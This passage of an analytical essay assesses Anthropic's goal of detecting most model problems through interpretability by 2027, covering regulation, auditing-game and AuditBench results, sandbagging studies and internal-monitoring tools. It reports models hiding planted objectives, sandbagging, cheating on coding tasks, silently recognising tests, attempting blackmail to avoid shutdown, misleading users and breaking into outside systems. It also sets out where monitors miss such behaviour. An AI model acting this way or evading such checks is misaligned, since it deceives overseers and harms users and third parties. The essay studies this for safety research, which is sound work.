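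Amodei has described a similar problem inside Anthropic. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, he wrote that when the company gave itself rigid lists of safety requirements, those that mattered very little could take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list at all. Anthropic could rewrite a voluntary policy, but legislation is much harder to change. The 95% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but the point is more credible because Amodei was admitting a weakness in his own company's rules.

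A mandate could also reward explanations that are plausible but wrong, as Anthropic warned NTIA. If a company had to pass a particular scan before it could sell a model, it would have a strong reason to train the model until it passed. Amodei warned in the 2025 essay that training on a tool's output destroys the tool's value as an independent check. The model would then be certified, but regulators could no longer rely on a tool that might otherwise have worked.

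These are good reasons not to write a particular scan into law. They are weaker reasons to oppose a law that requires a particular result or lets an agency update the test, although a badly chosen result can also distort research. They give little reason to oppose requiring outsiders to test how a model behaves. Anthropic argued more broadly in its July 2025 proposal that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. This argument also applies to behavioural tests. It counts against fixed standards, but a law can require regular testing while allowing the test to change.

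### The conclusion Amodei draws and the one critics suspect

Amodei objected to mandating interpretability, not to mandates in general. He had asked the Senate in 2023 for compulsory safety tests, and even the light-touch rules of 2025 included a legal duty to disclose. But the 2025 essay doesn't repeat his call for compulsory tests, so someone who read only that essay could easily conclude that he thought disclosure was enough.

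Amodei argues for light rules on the grounds that interpretability methods are still undeveloped. He doesn't argue that governments should hold back because interpretability will soon make AI safe, and the 2027 goal plays no part in his case for light rules. The goal weakens the case for leaving scans voluntary over the long run. If Anthropic learned to detect most model problems reliably, the methods would no longer be undeveloped, and his stated reason for not requiring them would be gone. His words "at least at this stage" allow for this, but he doesn't say what would end the stage, so a company could keep calling the methods immature for as long as that suited it.

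Critics have also overstated the essay's technical claims. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* began as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. It now includes a correction because, on a closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

In June 2026 Amodei gave other reasons why he had asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws might have missed the worst ones. Most policymakers and companies also resisted anything stricter, and measures such as transparency "felt like all that was possible". Neither reason depends on interpretability. When he decided binding rules had become necessary, he cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and did not claim that inspection methods had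 matured.

His account of the politics has some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state laws up to June 2026, found that modest bills resembling existing industry practice had passed while the most demanding had failed. But companies lobby on such bills, so these companies partly determine what is politically possible.

Suspicion is more warranted when a proposal delays a company's duties until the science matures but grants its benefits immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which described how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the bodies that would assess OpenAI's models. Anthropic's framework of the same month would have Congress leave state laws in place until it passed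 rigorous federal rules. Amodei's 2025 essay proposed no legal protection for companies in return for disclosure, though it would leave them free to release models that nobody could inspect.

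## What the technical results show about the 2027 goal

In April 2025 Amodei argued that interpretability was too undeveloped for governments to require companies to use it. Researchers have since tested many of its methods by intentionally giving models a known flaw and seeing whether investigators can find it. Interpretability helped in several of these tests, and Anthropic now uses it to examine new models before release. But investigators who studied only a model's behaviour often did as well or better, and the overall detection rates published for interpretability fall short of the 2027 goal of detecting "most" model problems.

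### The auditing game of 2025

The red-team experiment in Amodei's essay was an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in early 2025. The red team trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, had a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes containing chocolate and answers that recommended bottled water. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how the model pandered to these biases and concealed this aim from users. Adding chocolate to a recipe is harmless, but a model that secretly pursues high scores could do worse things if the scoring program had more serious weaknesses.

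*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) records that four teams looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

The result doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and some of that data described the biases, so a team could find the flaw by searching documents. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively, which suggests that at least one succeeded without much help from it.

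The success of three teams out of four doesn't establish a detection rate of 75%, because they all examined the same flaw in the same model. The game also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no model without a flaw. Anthropic couldn't rerun it with the same people because they now knew the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times without remembering earlier attempts.

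### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is the largest of these newer tests. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invented citations about AI safety. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models covering every combination.

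An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, then questioned each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
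|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's side of many conversations | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the opening words of many replies | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

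The three best tools were all behavioural. The investigator performed worse with honesty steering than with chat alone, because the steered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Other internal tools helped on some models. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on those that had learned from example conversations. On models given the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points. Developers don't know which of these models most resembles a future model that hides its aims, so an average over all 56 may not predict how well the tools would work on it.

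An internal tool helped the investigator identify one model's scepticism of AI regulation. By chatting with the model, the investigator succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a tool that listed the model's active features, which pointed the investigator towards AI governance and criticism of government. However, two of the behavioural tools raised this to 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The same kind of internal tool provided a relevant clue by listing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

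AuditBench can't show whether the tools raise too many false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses per model is also generous, because a company investigating ten suspicions, at least nine of them wrong or redundant, would need some way to choose among them. A stronger investigator might get more from the internal tools, though, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to exploit good evidence.

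### When sound models look guilty

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Their study did include models that were not sandbagging. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Regulators have reason to worry about sandbagging because a dangerous model that performs badly on purpose may escape stricter safeguards.

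The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, while the other three performed honestly but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours of investigation without retraining the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and mislabeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Guessing at random between the two labels would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

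Internal evidence was more useful here than the transcripts. The blue team used linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. Researchers train the weights on examples, such as honest and deceptive statements. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But harmless habits of sound models also triggered them, and the blue team found the scores hard to interpret and trust.

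The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its performance jumped. This restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model, though it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. A developer could use it to measure a model's abilities accurately without first deciding whether the model had been hiding them.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary models, because the red team had trained its models to fool the investigators. Taylor and colleagues also warned that a handful of models and one blue team were too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the investigators wrongly flagged all three sound models even though they had an internal tool, which is a poor result for a field that hopes to detect problems "reliably".

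### Turning activity into sentences

Since the 2025 game, Anthropic has developed tools whose output is easier to read than a list of features. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. One network writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information.

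*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI investigators using the method beat other investigators at examining an intentionally misaligned model, and could sometimes succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is an advance on the 2025 game, where the successful teams could read that data.

*Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, an article on the blog of the software company MindStudio, reports a success rate of 12–15% with the new tool and under 3% without it, at least a fourfold improvement. The investigator still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, so the tool would have to become several times better to find this flaw most of the time.

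The readable descriptions can also contain false claims and can change depending on which layer of the network the tool reads, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the method. A developer who reads that a model is "planning to deceive the user" would need to confirm this in some other way.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues presented a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. The model may never actually say them. To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the model's final layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is

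J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's own last step for choosing words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. An investigator reads the words with the highest scores.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the chocolate-favoring model from the 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when a user asked something unrelated, such as 17 times 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked for ordinary code, the top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a comparison model that had not learned to cheat showed almost none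 of these. The lens showed nothing unusual when the prompts didn't involve code.

The lens found traces of two planted flaws without waiting for the models to misbehave, which is close to what Amodei hoped a brain scan would do. But the researchers knew what the flaws were when they chose which words to count. An investigator who didn't know would have to notice "reward" among many unremarkable words and guess why it was there. Each experiment also used only one unflawed comparison model, and finding no suspicious words in that model is little evidence of how often the lens would raise false alarms across many models.

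The lens also revealed a weakness of behavioural testing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional email account in which it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, this result puts the true rate in this test below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case.

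Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, suggesting that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). It said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The original test had therefore made the model look safer than it would be if it believed the situation was real. It still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test wasn't the only reason for its good behaviour.

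The lens and the text-producing tool agree fairly well about when a model recognises a test. The text-producing tool flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. When a flagged point was compared with an unflagged one, the lens scored the flagged point higher about 85% of the time. This agreement makes both tools more credible, though they could be making the same mistakes.

Gurnee and colleagues declined to claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be enough to keep it safe. A well-practised bad behaviour might occur without producing any of these words, much as a person can drive home without thinking about the route. The lens also works best for ideas that can be named in one word.

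The paper also proposes a training method. The researchers trained a model to give ethical answers if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens during ordinary work, and the model behaved better. Suppressing the activity linked to such words removed much of the improvement. But a developer who uses this method can no longer treat the appearance of "honest" in the lens as independent evidence of honesty, a problem Amodei foresaw.

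### What interpretability added to system cards

In its system cards since late 2025, Anthropic has used interpretability mainly to investigate whether a model knows it is being tested and whether it knows it is doing something wrong. It is often impossible to tell either from a transcript.

The November 2025 alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5 covered what Anthropic calls evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. In one episode, a tester gave the model false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability. From the transcript alone, it could appear to be protecting Anthropic by hiding bad news. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens, they saw "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised the results as a trick. It still misled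 the user, but apparently not to protect Anthropic.

By the next release, behavioural measures had become harder to trust. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, spoke less often about being tested, but Anthropic warned that this apparent improvement was "confounded", because further analysis suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The text-producing tool helped the company find such cases. thezvi predicted that future Opus models would recognise tests better and mention them less. However, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had.

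In April 2026 Anthropic applied a wider set of internal tools to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, the company tracked features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Nine days later Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.7. When it suppressed that model's internal sign that it was being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier generations. The company considered this moderately concerning but released the model.

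The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 has a good example of what these tools add to behavioural tests. The tests had already found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses showed the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This helped to distinguish a model that misunderstands the rules from one that breaks them knowingly, which matters because clearer instructions might fix only a misunderstanding.

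In most of these examples, a tester notices suspicious behaviour and interpretability helps to explain it. The exception is when a model recognises a test without saying so, which testers can't see in a transcript. Interpretability has therefore been more useful for judging how far to trust behavioural tests than for finding dangerous aims that those tests missed.

Interpretability's effect on release decisions is hard to establish. In the clearest case, Opus 4.7, a worrying internal result didn't stop the release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release chiefly because of its hacking abilities, which ordinary tests can measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Interpretability may still have influenced models that were released, because a finding may lead a company to retrain a model or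 add safeguards before publishing anything.

Outsiders have also questioned how much confidence the cards justify. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, praised the card's thoroughness but argued that it underestimated evaluation awareness. The reviewer also objected that the AI systems judging Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family of models and might share its blind spots, which would make their agreement less reassuring. The review concluded that some of the card's verdicts were too confident, not that the model was unsafe.

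### The case for expecting less

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* within two weeks of Amodei's essay. Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda doubted that current research would produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Such a system could be good at hiding its aims, and investigators would have no complete list of its thoughts to check their readings against. His doubt is compatible with the 2027 goal if Anthropic meant only the models of 2027, which may be much easier to inspect than a superintelligent one.

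His scepticism partly reflected his team's disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, the second networks that researchers train to find features. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activity x as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a feature and each a is its strength at that moment. Training pushes this strength to zero for nearly all features. The error is whatever the sum doesn't reproduce, and it could contain an important thought. The network may also split one idea across several features or combine ideas that should be separate.

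In March 2025 the DeepMind team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful user requests, including those phrased in unfamiliar ways. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which need much less compute to train, and the team decided to give the method lower priority. AuditBench later reported a similar result. Sparse autoencoders gave the investigator little benefit on any type of model, despite individual successes such as with the model sceptical of regulation.

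In December, Nanda (2025) explained his team's turn to practical safety work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks connected to a safety goal and check their progress on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple adjustment to the model's activity had worked better than complex methods. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

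In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly that the search for neat mechanisms inside neural networks was misguided, because complex systems rarely reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to follow. A meteorologist, for example, doesn't forecast a storm by tracking every molecule. They thought years of effort had produced few practical results, and preferred "top-down" research that starts with patterns across the whole network, such as how its activity differs between honest and dishonest answers.

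Their criticism applies better to a complete explanation of a model than to the 2027 goal, which requires only detection. Top-down methods have a mixed record too. Probes were more useful than transcripts in the sandbagging game, but honesty steering, another top-down method, did badly in AuditBench.

Sparse autoencoders have also had some successes since these criticisms. Gurnee and colleagues found a feature that seemed to concern technical prose, based on the passages that activated it, but the lens linked it to "fake" and "suspicious". When they suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, the model identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The feature evidently influenced how the model judged the situation, but its obvious label would have been wrong, which also supports the critics' complaint that the features are hard to interpret.

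### Interpretability as one layer of defence

Nanda still thinks the research is worth funding. He wants a developer to combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability, and told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. The checks might also include "honeypots", which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. In the same interview, as reproduced in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that neither interpretability nor anything else can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Critics who reject interpretability for lacking such a guarantee would have to reject behavioural tests for the same reason.

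How much another layer helps depends on whether it catches what the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests find 58 of 100 flawed models and an interpretability tool, used alone, finds 15. These figures are close to the best rates in the two experiments described above, though nobody has tested the methods together in this way. If the two methods' successes are unrelated, the tool will find about 6 of the 42 models that the tests missed, for a total of 64. The tool will add nothing if it finds only flaws that are also easy to see in behaviour, but it could add all 15 if the flaws it finds are ones that behaviour conceals.

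AuditBench contains some evidence that different methods find different problems. The investigator did slightly worse overall when it could read reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated program for testing behaviour, than when it could only chat with the models. For models that gave in to mistaken users, it succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with the reports and 17 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 with the reports and 60 without them. Both methods test behaviour, so this supports using several tests more than it supports interpretability in particular.

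Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If two methods each wrongly flag 10% of sound models, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 19%. A company can reduce false alarms by counting a model as flawed only when both methods flag it, but it will then miss more flawed models.

A commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* raised a different difficulty. The commenter doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model was deceptive without pointing to something it had done. An official who had to justify blocking a release would probably face this problem. A transcript of attempted blackmail is easy to understand, but a list of words from the middle of a network needs an expert to interpret it, and the company's experts may disagree with that interpretation.

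### What revealed the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026, in which developers' models acted on outside systems without permission, give a rough idea of how companies discover serious problems. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated by examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, including the tens of thousands of messages and files they had exchanged. Investigators can read such records without looking inside a model.

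Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which took place in April. The public reports on the two companies' incidents do not attribute their discovery to an interpretability tool, or indicate whether anyone was running one at the time. The incidents therefore show that interpretability tools didn't prevent the harm, but not that such tools were in use and failed to detect it.

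A scan of a single model may be unable to find some of these problems. A group of agents can do things together that none of them would do alone, and a model may attack a real company because someone set up a test wrongly. Live monitoring might help more than a scan before release. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a company could run it continuously and send suspicious cases to a person.

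### The goal's four key terms

Even on a fairly generous reading of the goal's wording, the evidence available in December 2026 falls short.

| Term | Best current evidence | What Anthropic would still need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliably" | In AuditBench, internal tools ranged from somewhat helpful to slightly harmful, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. In the sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues, probes reacted to harmless habits. | Stable results across many kinds of model, with a low rate of false alarms on sound ones |
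| "Detect" | The lens of Gurnee and colleagues revealed traces of two planted flaws, and internal tools have found models that silently recognise tests. | Success by investigators who don't know what the flaw is or which words to look for |
| "Most" | MindStudio reports a 12–15% success rate for investigators using the text-producing tool on one misaligned model. The 58% rate in AuditBench came from a behavioural tool. | A rate above 50% on a varied set of flaws, with interpretability making a clear difference |
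| "Model problems" | The tests cover planted habits, hidden objectives, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. | Detection of serious flaws that arise by accident, including those that appear only when agents work together |

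## How the companies have tracked their own research goals

The published evidence falls short of the 2027 goal, but the companies' planning documents are a better guide to how seriously they pursued it. Anthropic has included interpretability in its safety plans since 2023, though the current version relies on it much less than the first did.

### Interpretability as evidence of safety

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the one below. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. It left level 4 undefined, but guessed that a model at that level might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

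For such a model, Anthropic sketched a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The company thought this would take "sufficient progress on the science of interpretability", as well as on alignment training and evaluation. The developer would need positive evidence of safety, not just a failure to find danger. Anthropic conceded that such evidence was "generally not possible today".

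The policy also contained the commitment to pause that Kaplan described to the Senate, so if the sketch of higher levels had become policy, slow progress in interpretability could have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing its best models. Amodei's 2025 essay contains nothing as demanding. But the sketch was not yet a commitment, since Anthropic called its ideas about higher levels speculative and expected the final version to look very different.

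*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) explored what an argument for the safety of a level 4 model might look like. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. Another relied on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model so that it can do little harm even if it is misaligned. The third relied on analysing the incentives that training gives the model. Grosse wrote that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The imagined developer in the sketches checks its methods by having a red team build a misaligned model that tries to evade them. Anthropic published the sketches as hypothetical examples, not as official policy.

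The requirement had become more general by May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The case would include "evidence on AI alignment", which could come from interpretability, but Anthropic no longer mentioned interpretability by name.

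Anthropic was never required to make that case, and it acknowledged on its Alignment Science Blog that it had never prepared a complete one. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the requirement to make an affirmative case.

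Anthropic therefore never had to produce the argument that it had once thought would require progress in interpretability. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring onerous duties or even a pause, so the company had a reason to avoid doing so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the company cited this perverse incentive as a reason for the rewrite.

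### What version 3.0 plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Interpretability appears in the company's plans for AI that can dramatically speed up research. A model reaches this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic says that once this happens, it will carry out systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and test its auditing methods against models designed to defeat them.

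For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It expects the argument to draw on monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive. It doesn't name interpretability as a source of that evidence.

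This fits Anthropic's usual preference for rules that require a result and leave the method open. To its credit, the company also put interpretability on the list of things it will have to do itself. However, it plans only to use interpretability. The reason for using it, to show that a model is safe, appears among the recommendations, which the company says it can't commit to "unilaterally and unconditionally". Anthropic could complete every planned assessment and still lack a strong argument that its model was safe.

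Anthropic does promise to require such an argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. It makes a similar promise for the case where every relevant competitor can already make such an argument. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful company. thezvi considers this the most likely situation and objects that Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument.

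The evidence might also be less trustworthy by then. Anthropic warns that AI systems may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. The same risk applies to interpretability, because companies increasingly use AI investigators to operate the tools and read their output, and a deceptive investigator could misreport what the tools find.

### The goal due in October 2026

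Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" but as public goals that it will openly grade. Anthropic set one of them, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", on 19 February 2026 with a due date of 1 October, and still listed it in June (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it would include interpretability findings in its alignment assessments and test its methods on intentionally misaligned models.

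The full text of the goal, which Anthropic keeps in its archive of former goals, is more exact than the summary. Under it, interpretability had to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic was highly confident of achieving the other parts of the assessment goal but only moderately confident about interpretability. It had carried out "several limited red-teaming exercises" and thought it needed more before it could call the testing thorough. It also warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's release.

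Anthropic named the weak part of its plan in advance and explained why it might fail, as a research group does when it expects to be held to a target. When the company amended the goal in July, it changed only the rule on when to update the public constitution and left the interpretability section as it was.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". Its update covers some parts of the goal much better than others:

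| What Anthropic set out to do | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Interpretability is an "important part" of the method, and all recent system cards contain evidence from it |
| Get information from it that behavioural tests do not provide | No separate assessment |
| Thoroughly test its alignment arguments, probably with intentionally misaligned models | It did this and published the findings in Risk Reports, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |
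| Regularly check a sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | It ran the check, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely |
| Assess certain powerful internal models within a reasonable time | No separate assessment |

The second item has some support in Anthropic's system cards, where interpretability work revealed that models recognised tests without saying so. The shortfall in the third item is more serious for the 2027 goal, because tests with planted flaws were the work most likely to produce a detection rate. Interpretability evidence in a system card can show that Anthropic used its tools, but not how many problems the tools missed.

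Anthropic did not say how many such tests it had planned or run, why it ran fewer than it intended, or whether the goal was completed or missed. It said it retired the goal because it wanted to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. That may be true, but the company had also promised to try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them, and the update doesn't give outsiders enough information to tell whether it kept that promise.

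On the same day, Anthropic gave a much clearer grade to its goal for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic had also called that goal a research problem, but it could count how often its system matched or beat the human entrants. A similar count of planted flaws found and missed would have made the alignment goal much easier to grade.

### A Roadmap without the 2027 goal

The 2027 goal isn't in the June copy of the Roadmap, the November copy from Anthropic (2026), or the archive. Anthropic says it moves goals to the archive once it has completed or substantially changed them, so this one was probably never on the public Roadmap.

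Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss Roadmap goals that the company failed to meet, but this requirement doesn't cover a goal that Amodei announced in an essay. If the date passes and the tools still can't detect most problems, the policy won't require Anthropic to report it. Amodei described progress in interpretability in January 2026, but he didn't measure it against the goal.

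There are innocent explanations. Amodei set the goal ten months before the Roadmap existed, and Anthropic may see it as an ambition for one research team, whereas the Roadmap is mainly for work that many departments must coordinate. Anthropic also removes some material from the public version, so employees may see goals that outsiders don't. And if "by 2027" means the end of that year, it is too early for a final grade.

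The goal's date does not justify leaving it out. In November the Roadmap contained goals due on 1 January and 1 July 2027, and Anthropic had been reporting on others well before their deadlines. Its list of updates is detailed enough to include a correction of a mistyped date. In May it postponed part of a project on extreme security by four and a half months, explaining that it had moved the resources elsewhere. In October it admitted that it had done little on the physical side of that project. Given how closely it tracked these goals, Anthropic could have published a short progress report on its best-known interpretability goal.

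After the October changes, the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic kept only a plan to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Further down the page, it still expected to be carrying out "systematic alignment audits" consistently by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. This passage is the same in the June copy, so Anthropic may not have revised it. Anthropic removed the detailed plan for those audits a few months before the earliest date it thought it might need them.

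Anthropic published the 2026 goal in detail, expressed doubt about the interpretability parts and later admitted that some of the work had fallen short. This suggests a sincere research target, since a company interested only in reassurance would have had little reason to volunteer the admission. The 2027 goal is much better known, but Anthropic has not defined it or graded it on the Roadmap, which is more consistent with a goal meant to reassure. Most likely, Anthropic takes interpretability seriously as research but has never managed Amodei's sentence as a company goal. Officials who treated that sentence as part of a plan would have been giving it more weight than Anthropic does in its own planning documents.

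Even the good evidence depends on the company's own account. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to remove from the published documents, so it is largely "grading its own homework". Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because concrete goals help outsiders judge whether the company's plans are realistic and how much progress it has made. The October update supports both points, because readers learned that Anthropic had fallen short but couldn't measure by how much.

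### OpenAI's four-year programme

OpenAI had earlier set a broader goal than Anthropic's and pledged resources to it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, its announcement of 5 July 2023, the company said it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on large amounts of computing power.

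OpenAI planned to use interpretability as one way to check the result. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and, separately, for problems in a model's internals. It would then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Anthropic adopted a similar combination for its alignment assessments in 2026. OpenAI also said that success would involve evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. That standard is still a matter of judgement, but unlike Amodei's goal, it gave the decision to people outside the company.

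The four-year aim was a research target, since OpenAI said it was not guaranteed to succeed. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a commitment because the company controlled its own computers. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would amount to 2% of the later total.

The team lasted about ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. Leike then joined Anthropic.

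OpenAI continued its interpretability research, and in June 2024 it published work that had extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. But the team responsible for the four-year aim no longer existed, even though more than three years remained to meet it.

Leike's resignation suggests that he took the target seriously, and the reports about computing power suggest that his employer didn't support it as promised. A legislator who trusted the programme in 2023 could have judged the researchers correctly but overestimated the company's commitment. The same could happen with any goal that depends on an executive continuing to fund it. The original deadline would have fallen in July 2027, so the two best-known dated promises in this area both have 2027 as their target year.

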